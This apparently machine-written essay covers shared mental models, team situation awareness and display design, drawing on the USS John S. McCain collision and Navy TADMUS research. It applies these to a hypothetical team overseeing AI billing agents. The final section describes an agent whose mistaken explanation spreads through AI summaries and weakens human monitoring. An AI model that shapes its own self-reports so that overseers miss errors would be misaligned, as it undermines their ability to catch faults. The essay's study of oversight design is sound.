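The other precautions take longer, and time is short when stress is high. Captain Rogers had less than four minutes, so he couldn't have spent two minutes on private writing and five on argument. The billing team can pause its agents and take the seven minutes if it has agreed beforehand that one person's doubt is enough for a pause. A remote assistant has only seconds to answer a driverless car, so any disagreement has to come afterwards, when colleagues judge a sample of past requests without seeing the assistant's answers.

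## Shared mental models and the measurement of team awareness

A billing team that pauses its agents to talk things over gains time only if everyone is right about what a pause does. Suppose approved changes waiting in a queue go into the live software at four o'clock even if the agents are paused, but Ruth and Imran both believe that a pause holds the changes back. They could listen carefully to each other and still be discussing a change when it takes effect.

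A team's shared mental model is the knowledge its members hold in common, including what pausing the AI system does. Researchers have tried since the early 1990s to measure this knowledge and find out whether it makes teams perform better. They disagree more sharply about a separate question, how to measure a team's awareness of events as they happen.

### What a shared mental model contains

Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas applied the idea to teams in 1990, after noticing that expert teams could often coordinate without speaking. According to Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017), in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, they later divided the contents into four parts. In the billing team, these would be:

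- **Equipment:** what the pause button does, and what the alert panel leaves out.
- **Task:** why a change to file permissions matters more just before the agents go live.
- **Interaction:** who has which role, and who has to tell whom about what.
- **Teammates:** that Imran knows databases well, say, but is new to file permissions.

Most later studies merge these into knowledge of the task and knowledge of the team.

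### Comparing what people think

In a common method, researchers list the main concepts in a job and ask each team member to rate how closely every pair is related. A program called Pathfinder turns each person's ratings into a network of the closest links and calculates how much two people's networks overlap. Rating is tedious because 20 concepts make 190 pairs.

Other researchers use concept maps, on which each person places actions in order or assigns them to teammates. A questionnaire is quicker, but if it asks people to rate statements such as "We understand each other", it measures whether they feel they understand each other, and they could be wrong.

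The way shared mental models are measured affects how well they predict teamwork. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 23 studies and correlated each kind of score with teamwork, such as planning, coordinating and backing each other up. The correlation was 0.27 for paired ratings, 0.17 for concept maps and −0.05 for questionnaires. The questionnaire figure comes from only five studies with very different results, so it doesn't show that questionnaires are useless. All the methods did predict team performance, though to different degrees.

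In most of these studies, the researchers also chose the concepts. If they had left the queue off the billing team's list, nobody would have discovered that Ruth and Imran were wrong about it.

### Agreeing and being wrong

Similarity is how closely members' mental models match each other, and accuracy is how closely they match a correct model, usually an expert's. For example, four concepts in the billing team's job are the pause, the running agents, the queued changes and the four o'clock connection. The engineer who built the system would draw two links between them: the pause affects the running agents, and the connection releases the queued changes.

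Ruth and Imran each link the pause to the running agents and, wrongly, to the queued changes. The score for two maps is the number of links they share divided by the number of different links in the two maps combined. Ruth and Imran share both of their links, so their similarity is 100 percent. Each of them shares one link with the engineer, out of three different links, so each has an accuracy of 33 percent.

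Dana's map is the same as the engineer's, so her accuracy is 100 percent, but its similarity to each colleague's map is only 33 percent. The team's similarity, averaged across the three pairs, is 56 percent, and so is its average accuracy. If Ruth and Imran persuade Dana to adopt their map, similarity rises to 100 percent and accuracy falls to 33 percent. A manager who tracked only similarity would think the conversation had gone well, although the only person who could have pointed out the mistake now shares it.

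The same problem affects measures of shared situation awareness. Saner et al. (2009) found that scores that ignore members' errors may overestimate how well people will perform.

In past studies, though, accuracy has predicted performance only slightly better than similarity has. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus), a larger analysis also from 2010, reports correlations with performance of 0.34 for accuracy and 0.30 for similarity, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One possible reason is that most teams in these studies had learned their task from competent instructors, so when they agreed, they usually agreed on something true. People who supervise a new AI system may have no such instructor, and a mistaken idea about what the system can do could spread through the whole team.

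### Three ways to measure a team's awareness

Mental models change slowly enough that researchers can measure them by asking people to fill in a grid of ratings. Awareness of the current situation is harder to measure, and researchers disagree about where it exists. *Is situation awareness all in the mind* sets out three positions: awareness exists in people's minds, in the objects they use, or in the interaction between the two.

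In Endsley's method for measuring situation awareness, a researcher stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks each person what is going on, what it means and what will happen next. The researcher then scores the answers against the simulator's record.

Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their colleagues study how people and equipment interact, an approach set out in *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006). They use recordings and interviews to list the pieces of information that a task depends on, draw the connections between them, and mark which person or device used each piece at each stage. *Distributed situation awareness in an Airborne Warning and Control System* (Stewart, Stanton and colleagues) applies the theory to a military radar aircraft, treating both the crew and the equipment as agents that each held part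 of the awareness.

Nancy Cooke and Jamie Gorman treat awareness as something a team does. They introduce an unexpected obstacle into an exercise, such as a broken radio link, and record who notices it, who tells whom, and whether the team overcomes it.

### What each measure would miss in the billing team

Suppose a researcher uses Endsley's method on the billing team at ten to four and asks each person only about their own job. Ruth correctly says that the system has blocked an agent's file requests, Imran correctly describes the permission change, and Dana gives the right time for the live connection. The team gets a perfect score even though customer data is at risk.

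Endsley could reply that these are the wrong questions. Her definition requires each member to know what his or her responsibilities demand, and Dana's include knowing whether it is safe to go live. If asked whether any agent might reach customer data, she would have said no and failed. That is a fair answer, but to ask that question, the researcher has to think of the danger before the team does. The question might also alert Dana to the problem, so the researcher could not then observe whether she would have noticed it herself. And if the freeze came just as Ruth was dialling Dana's number, the scores would not show that Dana was about to get the information.

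A network map would make the gap between the three easier to see, because it would show each fact beside the person who held it, with no lines connecting the three. But if Ruth had told Dana about "some permission errors", the researcher would draw a line from Ruth to Dana, and the map alone would not show that Dana had failed to grasp what the errors meant. The researcher would also draw the map afterwards, when it is much easier to see which facts belonged together.

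Cooke and Gorman's method might have nothing to measure here. The system blocks a file request most weeks, so nobody on the team met an obvious obstacle that afternoon. The researcher would have to stage one, for example by planting a harmless agent that behaves suspiciously. This would test the whole chain from Ruth's alert to Dana's button. However, if Dana stopped the agents because the launch was running late, the team would pass without having understood anything.

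### How the two sides answer each other

Proponents of the distributed view object that Endsley's approach treats a team's awareness as the sum of what its members know. The sum leaves out the exchanges between members, and it doesn't count knowing where to find a fact one doesn't know. Cooke and Gorman similarly object that team members can each do well on a test and still fail to work together. Individual tests are also poorly suited to teams that include machines, since it is unclear how to give software a questionnaire.

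Endsley reviewed such criticisms in 2015 and concluded that they rest on misunderstandings of her model. She has a point about the criticism that it simply adds up the awareness of individual members. Under her definition, a team's awareness is deficient if any member lacks something essential, however much the others know, whereas in a sum the others' knowledge could make up for the gap. Defenders of her model can also object that a log contains data but is not aware of anything.

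Proponents of the distributed view can answer that it doesn't require believing that a log is aware. The network map traces where information went, and it would show a log that nobody opened as a dead end, which is useful to whoever has to redesign the work. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the word "awareness", as it was with Hutchins's claim that a navigation team thinks. The practical difference is that a low score on Endsley's questions would be a reason to train Dana or change her screen, while a gap in the network would be a reason to change who sends what to whom.

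A company could combine the methods, since each covers something that another leaves out. It could plant a suspicious agent, stop the exercise after ten minutes to ask all three people what they think is happening, and then trace the messages. Teams that supervise AI agents are also easier to test than most. A researcher can't freeze a real ship or aircraft, but the billing team can pause its agents during normal work, and the software already records most of the data needed for a network map.

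### Do the scores predict performance?

Research on mental models has produced much more evidence about team performance than research on shared awareness has. The larger 2010 analysis by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus combined 65 studies of team cognition, which includes both shared mental models and transactive memory (a team's knowledge of who knows what). The average correlation between team cognition and performance was 0.38 after correcting for imprecise measurement and 0.33 before. If both scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.38 means that about 62% of teams with above-average cognition also perform above average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

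The link was stronger when raters judged the team's performance (0.44) than when researchers used an objective measure such as a simulation score (0.31). Raters may give a team credit for seeming well coordinated, so the lower figure is probably the safer estimate.

Good teams also tend to get on and coordinate well, which could explain the link between team cognition and performance. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus checked this by first predicting performance from team cohesion and observed teamwork, which together explained 11.6 percent of the variation between teams. Adding team cognition raised this to 18.4 percent, so it seems to make a separate contribution, though most of the variation comes from other factors.

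Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2017 with nearly twice as many studies.

| | 2010 | 2017 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All team cognition | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Shared mental models | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Transactive memory | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Extra variation explained by team cognition | 6.8 points | 5.0 points |

*Corrected correlations with team performance*

The overall figure held up, but knowing who knows what (transactive memory), which looked more important than having similar knowledge in 2010, looked less important by 2017. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that teams have become more specialised and spread out, so they depend more on a common understanding of the problem. If the older studies stayed in the database unaltered, the newer ones must have averaged an uncorrected correlation of only about 0.17 for transactive memory, compared with 0.37 in the older ones. Changes in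 how researchers measured it could also produce a drop that large. This evidence isn't enough for a company to decide whether to teach supervisors the same things or teach them who the specialists are.

Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, examined which teams benefit most. The average correlation was again 0.35, but this adds little confirmation because the analysis has almost the same total sample as the one from 2017. The correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.42 across kinds of team, and was among the strongest in teams that relied heavily on people outside the team (0.41). Niler and colleagues think shared knowledge matters most in teams with little else to hold them together, such as a clear chain of command or a common office. By that reasoning, it would matter more for supervisors in three time zones with no one in charge than for the billing team,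 where everyone knows that Dana decides.

All these figures are correlations. A similar view of the job may help people work together, but working well together may also give them that view.

### An emergency-response team with AI members

McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021), in *Who/What Is My Teammate*, tested whether people's sense of shared understanding is associated with better performance when some teammates are machines. The teams managed simulated emergencies and consisted of only people, two people and an AI agent, one person and two agents, or only agents.

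The all-human teams scored lowest on both performance and team situation awareness, and the all-AI teams performed best. Yet people in the all-human teams reported the most team cognition, and people in mixed teams gave ratings 58 percent lower. Perceived team cognition did not predict performance.

Shared understanding may still be valuable despite this result. The agents may have been better at the task, so that replacing a person with an agent raised the score but also made the remaining people feel less understood. The team cognition ratings also came from member surveys, and questionnaires were the poorest predictor of teamwork in the 2010 comparison of methods.

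The result also reflects the technology of its time. McNeese and colleagues explained that AI teammates often did not use ordinary language because the technology was too unreliable. People who work with today's agents can ask them what they are doing and get a fluent answer. This would probably make people feel better understood, but it might not help them understand the agents any better.

### What the Navy's training changed

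After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the US Navy set up a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. The program developed a decision-support display and also tried to train the teams in combat information centers to understand each other's work.

Researchers began by counting the problems teams had. In *Enhancing Team Performance in Tactical Environments*, Duncan, Burns and colleagues describe how observers followed two crews of about 30 people through two weeks of training and recorded 75 distinct problems. Communication accounted for 44 percent. In 12 cases someone failed to pass on what a teammate expected, in another 12 people could not interpret what they heard, and in nine nobody followed up. Another 27 percent were failures to predict or explain what a teammate was doing. Only 9 percent involved using the ship's systems incorrectly, but the observers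 left out simple problems with operating equipment, which crews tended to sort out during the exercise.

Cross-training teaches people what their teammates do and need to know. Duncan and colleagues built a computer program for this, the Team Model Trainer. Expert sailors helped them draw up a grid of who should tell whom about what. A trainee then sat at a simulated station, listened to recorded voices of the rest of the team, and had to anticipate what each person would need. Trainees could replay a scenario as often as they liked and compare their performance with an expert's.

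Four newly formed Navy teams each practised for three hours on a simulator and completed a 30-minute air-defence scenario. The members then spent three hours with the trainer and completed a second, similar scenario. Their average score on a questionnaire about who should tell whom what rose from 58.2 to 67.4 out of 96, a statistically significant increase.

The evidence that the teams worked better is weaker, and the paper's figures seem to be mixed up. Duncan and colleagues report that teamwork scores improved, at a lenient standard of significance (p < 0.1), and that the teams' results did not change significantly. But the test statistic given for teamwork, 2.61, matches the printed scores for results, which rose from 10.0 to 13.8. The printed teamwork scores rose from 58 to 62.8, and nearly three-quarters of that gain came from a single team. Either way, these scores had no control group,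 so some or all of the improvement could have come from doing a second scenario.

A later comparison with four untrained teams measured how much people talked. The average number of questions per scenario fell from 53 to 37 in the trained teams and from 30 to 27 in the untrained teams. Fewer questions could mean that people were offering information before anyone had to ask for it. But the two groups evidently differed before anyone was trained, because the trained teams asked far more questions at the start, and they still asked more at the end.

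In team self-correction, a team learns to review its own performance. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) describes the steps. Before a scenario, the team agrees on what it wants to do better. Observers note good and bad examples of how members exchange information, communicate, support each other and take the initiative. An instructor leads the review after the first scenario. After the next one, the team's commander leads the review, and the members have to recall specific moments that went well or badly and decide what to change.

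Johnston and colleagues planned to compare eight six-person teams that had this training, a decision-making course and the new display with eight that had none of the three. That design could show whether the combination helped, but not how much of the benefit came from the reviews. They also had great difficulty getting raters to agree on how well a team had done, so they rewrote their scoring criteria and retrained the raters.

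**Adaptation training** teaches a team to recognise signs of stress in itself and switch to a way of working that needs less talk. Sperry (1995), in *Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams*, analysed data from an experiment on this training at the Naval Postgraduate School. The best teams had better teamwork than the others and more confidence in the officer in charge, but they also reported a heavier workload. High stress reduced communication and coordination skills. Sperry compared better teams with worse ones, so the results don't show what the training achieved. Duncan and colleagues cite a 1994 study, by the researchers who ran the experiment, in which trained teams performed better while communicating less.

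Sperry also compared how often people passed on information without being asked with how often someone had to request it. If Ruth sends her colleagues 12 useful facts unprompted in an afternoon and they have to ask her for four more, her ratio is three to one. A rising ratio suggests that she is learning what they need, but it would also rise if her colleagues were too busy to ask.

Other research gives more reason to think that team training works in general. Delise et al. (2010) combined 21 studies and found that team training was associated with better teamwork and better task performance, including on objective measures.

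### Training people who supervise AI

Neither the Navy's work nor the study by McNeese and colleagues shows how much cross-training would help supervisors of AI. The Navy trained people to share information about ships and aircraft, and McNeese and colleagues compared kinds of team rather than ways of training them. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) points out that most models of how people work with automation assume one person and one machine, so they offer little guidance on what a group of supervisors should learn about each other.

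The billing company could easily try the Navy's methods because it has records of everything the agents did. Imran could replay last month's alerts from Ruth's position and say which ones he would want to hear about. Ruth could do the same with a few of his code changes. To find out whether the training worked, the company would need some untrained teams for comparison, a quiz with known answers, and a planted fault for both groups to find. With four teams in each group, as in the Navy's comparison, the company could detect only a very large effect.

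The part about equipment would be the hardest to teach. A ship's radar changes little from year to year, but a company may replace the model behind its agents several times a year. What the team has learned about how the agents usually fail could then be out of date for all three members at once. A similarity score would not reveal the problem because they would still agree with each other. The company would have to write a new answer key after each change, and nobody may know the right answer to some questions about what an agent will do in an unfamiliar situation.

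## How displays and controls shape what a team believes

A company can display some facts about its equipment instead of teaching supervisors all of them. For example, it could put a note beside the billing team's pause button saying that approved changes still go live at four o'clock, which would give Ruth and Imran a chance to correct their mistake. But people can miss a fact even when it's on the screen in front of them. On the destroyer USS John S. McCain, two sailors each had a screen that named the station controlling the steering. Neither noticed that the name had changed, and within four minutes the ship collided with a tanker.

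### A ship that never lost its steering

The collision in the Singapore Strait on 21 August 2017 killed 10 sailors and injured 48. According to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), the crew believed they had lost steering, although it was available throughout.

Before dawn, the McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. The helmsman was controlling both the rudder and the propellers from a console with touch screens and a wheel. At 5:19 the captain saw the helmsman struggling to do both and ordered a second sailor, the lee helmsman, to take over the thrust, or propeller power, at the next console.

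The crew had to transfer control of the ship's two propeller shafts one at a time. While they did this, someone also moved the steering to the lee helmsman's console. The NTSB concluded that the steering transfer was unintentional and probably came from the lee helmsman's side. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica, report that all three sailors at the consoles denied touching anything that could have caused the steering transfer. The system's digital logs contained no sign of a malfunction.

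At 5:20:39, the helmsman called out that he had lost steering, after turning his wheel had no effect. He had been holding the rudder 1 to 4 degrees to the right to counter the current, according to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*. With nobody doing this, the ship began to turn left. The captain remembered staring at an indicator that showed the rudder at zero degrees. That reading could mean either that the rudder was broken or that it was working but nobody was steering it.

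Another error made the turn faster. The controls for the two shafts had moved together on the helmsman's console, but the transfer separated them. When the captain ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots, the order passed through two officers to the lee helmsman, who unknowingly slowed only the left shaft. The ship swung more than 45 degrees to the left in 79 seconds.

The crew then tried to steer from a station at the stern. The bridge helm and the stern station each had a red button that transferred control to that station, but many sailors thought the bridge button sent control to the stern. So within half a minute, a sailor at the stern took the steering, a sailor on the bridge took it back while trying to hand it over, and the stern had to take it again. The stern station was also set to 33 degrees left rudder without its helmsman knowing, so the rudder swung hard left before the tanker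 struck at 5:23:58.

One of the NTSB's 27 findings, all reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker, is that the crew would probably have avoided the collision if they had pressed the red button on the bridge as soon as the helmsman reported the problem. Soule's blog post on the official reports, *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, explains that the officer in charge of the watch did not press it because she thought the steering system was already in backup manual mode. According to the NTSB, she was right about the mode, but the button would also have returned steering to the helm.

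The Maritime Executive's *USS McCain Collision* reports that the Navy also found that neither the senior officers nor the others on watch questioned the report of lost steering. They had reason to believe it, because the system had issued 63 alerts that month, most of them about steering, and they had learned to expect steering failures. Like the label "F-14" on the Vincennes, "loss of steering" was one person's interpretation that the rest of the team treated as an observation.

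### What the screens, training and procedures contributed

The indicator showing which station had control was a small box of green text, slightly larger than the type in an ordinary letter. Its size would have mattered less in the system's normal, computer-assisted mode, where sailors at both stations had to press a button before steering could move between them. But about 45 minutes before the transfer, the captain had ordered backup manual mode, in which one station could take control alone. An offer of control then "existed at all the other control stations" (Navy report, quoted in Paradies, 2017). The designers allowed this so that if an attack destroyed the bridge, sailors elsewhere could take over without waiting for anyone there to agree.

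Months of false alarms had made the captain distrust the automation, so he chose the backup mode, which also disabled a safeguard unrelated to those alarms. He told investigators that two other captains also thought the automated functions were too complex for crowded waters. The NTSB recommended that destroyers use the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency, but captains may resist that advice while those modes keep raising false alarms.

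Training and procedures were also inadequate. The lee helmsman and the sailor supervising both consoles had come from a cruiser without this system. Sailors on the McCain did not have to show that they could transfer control between stations to qualify for the watch. The chief petty officer responsible for training them had received at most an hour of instruction. The ship's written procedures left out how to shift steering between bridge stations, and the technical manual did not explain the indicator that showed whether the two shafts were linked. The crew were also tired, averaging about five hours' rest in the previous 24.

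The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to the weak training and procedures. It also found that the touch-screen design "increased the likelihood of the operator errors" and listed the use of backup mode as a contributing factor. Miller and colleagues put more weight on the design. Others at ProPublica built a replica of the consoles, and *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* doubts that any amount of training could have been enough. That goes too far, since nobody tested trained sailors on the replica, and other destroyers had used the system for years without a major accident. But even a well-trained helmsman would have had to remember to look for the green text while the ship was turning towards other vessels in the dark. Making the text larger would have been much cheaper than retraining every crew.

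The Navy decided to put physical throttles back on its destroyers. Naval Technology quotes the NTSB's reasoning that a person can confirm by sight or touch whether mechanical throttles are working in unison. An officer behind the lee helmsman might also notice one lever out of line with the other. The fleet wanted the change too. In the Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers*, an admiral says complaints about the digital throttle were the most common feedback. These are sensible arguments and strong preferences, but not a comparison of crews using the two kinds of control.

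Physical throttles would also solve only part of the problem, because the helmsman already had a physical wheel, and it still turned after it stopped controlling the rudder.

A large display gives everyone the opportunity to catch an error, but someone still needs to be assigned to monitor it. On a destroyer similar to the McCain, NTSB investigators could see the propeller speed displays from almost anywhere on the bridge. Yet on the McCain, the throttles were mismatched for more than a minute and nobody noticed. The NTSB found that no one on the bridge was monitoring how the lee helmsman carried out his orders.

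### Showing who holds control

When a screen shows who is in control, team members know whom to ask and can see whether a handover has worked. The name should change on the screens of both the person giving up control and the person taking it, with a sound or a spoken confirmation, because the first has no reason to be looking at the indicator.

Requiring both people to confirm a transfer can also prevent mistakes. Suppose a person picks the wrong item in one of every 200 transfers, and the colleague who has to confirm notices the error nine times in ten. A wrong transfer then goes through once in 2,000 transfers. But this requirement also means nobody can take over from a colleague who has collapsed or left the room. Some ships use a simpler safeguard. The NTSB's *Collision between Offshore Supply Vessel Jack Edwards and Cargo Vessel Julie C* describes a system in which the person taking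 control at another console normally presses a takeover button twice. The second press guards against an accidental touch, but not against someone misunderstanding what the button does.

A name on the screen can also mislead. If Ruth sees that Dana can stop the agents, she may assume that Dana is watching them, when Dana could be in a meeting. Showing when Dana last responded would help. After the McCain's collision, the Navy warned its destroyer crews that having four control locations on the bridge created a risk of "loss of awareness of control location". It also told captains always to split steering and speed between two sailors, as the McCain's captain had done. The NTSB faulted him for changing the arrangement so close to other ships.

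People outside the team may need to see its actions too. The McCain was not transmitting the identification signal that merchant ships use to track one another, and its crew did not announce the steering problem by radio. *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, found that the tanker's crew saw the McCain turn and assumed it would pass safely ahead.

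### Current values or trends

The Navy set up its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress program after the Vincennes disaster, and researchers began by observing how teams coped with their existing displays. Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe ten pilot sessions in a simulated combat information center. (Susan Hutchins is not the Edwin Hutchins who studied navigation teams.) Observers recorded 148 errors. In 33 cases the team lost the overall picture, and in 21 nobody acted on a teammate's message. More than half of the 33 came from a single scenario, so the count depends heavily on which situations the researchers chose. Some teams also confused the track numbers of different aircraft, including those of a neutral aircraft and a hostile one.

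Many of the problems involved memory. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) gives the example of contact 7022, an aircraft now at 10,000 feet. To realise that it is diving, an officer has to remember that it was at 14,000 feet a minute ago and subtract. He may be switching between three or four aircraft in that minute and have to remember the altitude of each.

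The direction of change matters most when the current value is ambiguous. Hutchins and colleagues explain that the Navy generally did not consider an aircraft above 20,000 feet a threat, and was more suspicious of one below 10,000. The airliner that the Vincennes shot down climbed from below 10,000 feet into the range between the two, so its altitude alone could not have shown that it was not a threat. The crew needed to see that it was climbing, but their large screens did not show altitude.

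The program therefore built a display that drew each aircraft's altitude and distance as a line over time and replayed the line whenever an officer selected it. An arrow beside the altitude showed whether it was rising, steady or falling. Shaded areas showed how far the aircraft's and the ship's weapons could reach, so the officers didn't have to recall those ranges.

Ruth has a similar memory problem. If her panel shows only the past hour, she might see one blocked file request at two o'clock, one at three and one at twenty to four. Each looks like the mistyped file name she sees most weeks. A line covering the past month would show that all three requests came in one afternoon.

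But how a trend looks depends on what the designer plots. If the billing system plots blocked requests as a share of all requests, three out of 600 would be only half a percent, and the line would look flat. A trend also gives little warning of an agent whose first unusual action is the harmful one. Ruth would still want to see individual events, at least for the most important files.

### A label or the evidence behind it

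A label such as "hostile" or "low priority" saves time and gives everyone the same word to use, but the team may stop noticing how uncertain the judgment was and what it was based on. Raw data keeps those details, but each person has to work out what they mean. Hutchins and colleagues count about twelve variables that bear on the identity and intent of a single aircraft. The captain of the McCain had raw data in front of him showing the rudder at zero degrees, but it did not help him.

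As a compromise, the Navy's display classified each aircraft as a threat, a non-threat or unknown, and a window called "Basis for Assessment" listed the evidence for and against that classification. The window also listed what was still unknown and what an officer would have to assume to accept the classification. Officers could look up the same information for the other possible classifications. Morrison and the other designers hoped this would draw attention to facts that didn't fit.

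On the Vincennes, such a list might have shown "climbing" and "no fighter radar detected" as evidence against the F-14 label. It might also have cast doubt on the military transponder reply, because a list drawn from the ship's main computer would not have included that reply, and somebody might have asked where the operator had got it.

In a list, five weak points in favour can look stronger than one decisive point against, and reading every point takes time. The software also determines what goes on the list, so the team may overlook anything its designers didn't think to include. On the billing team's screen, the true statement "test fails without this change" would count in favour of Imran approving the looser file permissions, though it doesn't show that the change is safe.

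### How the Navy's display performed

In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) tested a decision support display with eight expert Navy teams. The display was for each team's two senior members, the commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who advises the commanding officer and directs much of the fight. Each team worked through two scenarios with only its usual equipment and two with the display added, making 32 runs in total. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous aircraft and little time.

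| What the researchers measured | With the new display |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts identified early and midway through | Significantly more |
| Critical contacts identified late | No clear difference |
| Timely defensive action against imminent threats | Significantly more |
| Warning contacts or aiming radar at them | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Significantly fewer |
| Share of talk that concerned critical contacts | No significant difference |

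*A contact is an aircraft or vessel that the team is tracking.*

Spotting the important contacts sooner helps because it leaves more time to find out what they are. By the end of a scenario, teams without the display had caught up, perhaps because the danger had become obvious.

About a fifth of all communication was to clear something up. With the display, teams were less likely to ask about speed, altitude or electronic signals, all of which it showed. They asked just as often where a contact was on the map, because in this version the map was a separate screen with no link to the display. Questions fell only for information the display showed, which makes it more likely that the display caused the drop.

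The result for sensor data was only just significant, and the analysis overstated its strength by treating eight teams as 16 pairs of measurements. Morrison and colleagues suggested that warnings might not have increased because commanders felt well informed and able to wait. That may be so, but an increase could equally have counted as a success, so the number of warnings is weak evidence either way. They also couldn't separate the effects of the display's parts. The officers were looking at the display in 66 percent of the observers' checks, mostly at its upper half, which held the altitude history and a summary of each contact. They rated the evidence list as substantially helpful when data conflicted and they had time to use it, but the test did not establish that the list stopped anyone from accepting a wrong label.

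The officers rated the whole display 5.97 out of 7 for usefulness. They were less keen on a window of coloured squares that compared each contact with the profile of a known threat, and the designers dropped it from the next version.

Talking less may also make it harder for a team to catch errors. When sailors on the Palau called out bearings, colleagues could hear a mistake and object. Officers who read altitudes silently from a screen don't depend on someone repeating a number correctly, but nobody can hear them misread it. However, with the display, officers tended to be more precise about which contact they meant, and teammates asked about ambiguous orders somewhat more often, though that increase was not statistically significant.

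### One screen for everyone or one for each role

A shared display saves people from describing what they can all see. It also spreads mistakes quickly, as when everyone on the Vincennes could read the same wrong label. Separate displays let each person concentrate on their own work, but they don't guarantee independent judgments. According to Hutchins and colleagues, five people on the Vincennes looking at separate displays all wrongly reported that the airliner was descending. They could hear one another, which was probably enough to spread the error.

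In Gao and colleagues' experiment with 24 simulated robots, pairs who shared both the view and control of the robots had a lower workload but did not find more victims. This comes close to a direct test of a shared display, but the experiment can't separate the display's effect from that of shared control.

A shared screen should also hide colleagues' verdicts until everyone has formed their own, since people may check less once they can see a reliable colleague's verdict. Some labels that look like evidence, such as "low priority", are verdicts too and should also be hidden until then.

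A wall display can also hold more than a team will read. If the billing company put up ten facts about each of its twelve agents, reading all 120 would take four minutes at two seconds each. In practice, each team member would glance at the display and assume that someone else had read the rest.

### Interfaces for overseeing AI

In workshops in 2025, Faas and colleagues asked four groups of three, each made up of psychologists or computer scientists, to check an AI system's exam grading and design a better interface on paper. The participants preferred to focus on borderline grades or on where they thought the AI was weak, such as wrongly awarded points, rather than check every answer. They also wanted the interface to help them understand how the AI reached its decisions.

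An interface that sorts answers this way would direct attention toward the most likely errors and away from unexpected ones. If the AI confidently gives full marks to a wrong answer, that answer won't appear among the borderline cases. A supervisor with time for 20 of the 82 answers could check 15 that the interface suggests and 5 chosen at random. The random checks would also give her some idea of how many errors the sorting misses.

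Faas and colleagues combined workshop participants' ideas with psychological research on what makes work satisfying to arrive at twelve considerations for designers. These considerations aren't based on a comparison of how many errors people caught with different interfaces. Keeping overseers motivated is a reasonable aim, since bored people stop looking, but a pleasant interface can still hide important errors.

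### A common screen for the billing team

The three supervisors should keep their own screens for detailed work. The shared screen needs to show only the facts that more than one of them has to know. At ten to four, it might look like this.

| Line | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Deadline | Agents connect to live customer accounts in 10 minutes |
| Who can stop the agents | Dana, last responded at 3:38 |
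| Effect of a pause | Agents stop; approved changes still go live at 4:00 |
| Agent 7, file access | 3 blocked requests today, usually 1 in a week (Ruth checking) |
| Agent 7, code | Proposed change loosens file permissions (Imran reviewing) |
| Open question | Can agent 7 reach customer files? (Nobody assigned) |

Grouping facts by agent instead of by the person who found them is the most useful choice here, because it puts Ruth's fact directly above Imran's. This grouping would fail if one agent had made the file requests and another had written the change. The screen could also group events by the files they affect, though every extra grouping makes the screen longer.

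The word "probably" does not appear. If Ruth thinks the requests are typing errors, she can say so after Imran and Dana have looked at them. The lines about agent 7 should come from the system's own records, with a link to each event, because an error in an AI-written summary could mislead all three people in the same way.

Somebody also has to be responsible for the last line. Any of the three could add a question, and the screen could sound an alert if the question still had no name beside it ten minutes before the deadline. The company should keep such alerts rare, or the team may start to treat them as the McCain's captain treated his steering alarms.

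If Dana leaves early, she and her deputy should both confirm the transfer of her authority to stop the agents, and Ruth and Imran should be able to see the name change on the screen. If Dana can't be reached, the deputy needs a way to take over alone, which should trigger a sound that they all hear. They should make any planned transfer well before four o'clock. To test the screen, the company could ask each person at random moments who can stop the agents and what a pause would do, and compare answers from days with the screen and days without it.

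## When the AI supplies the evidence about itself

The billing team's shared screen would describe agent 7 using records that the agent did not write. This is hard to sustain because a dozen agents produce more records than three people can read. The company may have an AI system summarise the records, ask the agents to report on their own work, and rely on the reasoning that the agents write out as they go. The supervisors would then get most of their information about the agents from AI systems, including the agents themselves.

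Suppose agent 7 treats a folder called "test accounts" as invented customer data, when it holds copies of real customer data. The agent writes in its proposed change that a test needs access to the folder, and an AI summariser draws on that explanation. Ruth's summary of the alerts reads "blocked requests for test data", Imran's reads "opens test data so that a failing test can run", and Dana's reads "no customer data affected". When the three compare notes, their summaries agree. On the Vincennes, people who repeated a colleague's report could in principle remember where they had heard it. Here the software repeats the agent's explanation, and each supervisor sees it in different words on a different screen.

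### What a common source costs

Suppose the code reviewers Imran and Leila each miss a fault with probability q, and their misses have correlation r. The probability that both miss it is:

q² + r × q × (1 − q)

The result is q² if their misses are independent (r = 0) and q if they always miss the same faults (r = 1), in which case Leila adds nothing. The table uses q = 0.2.

| Correlation (r) | Faults both miss | Share of Imran's misses that Leila also misses |
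|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

At r = 0.5, Leila still catches 80 percent of all faults, but only 40 percent of those Imran misses. The correlation can also be negative if the two look for different things, and at r = −0.25 no fault would get past both.

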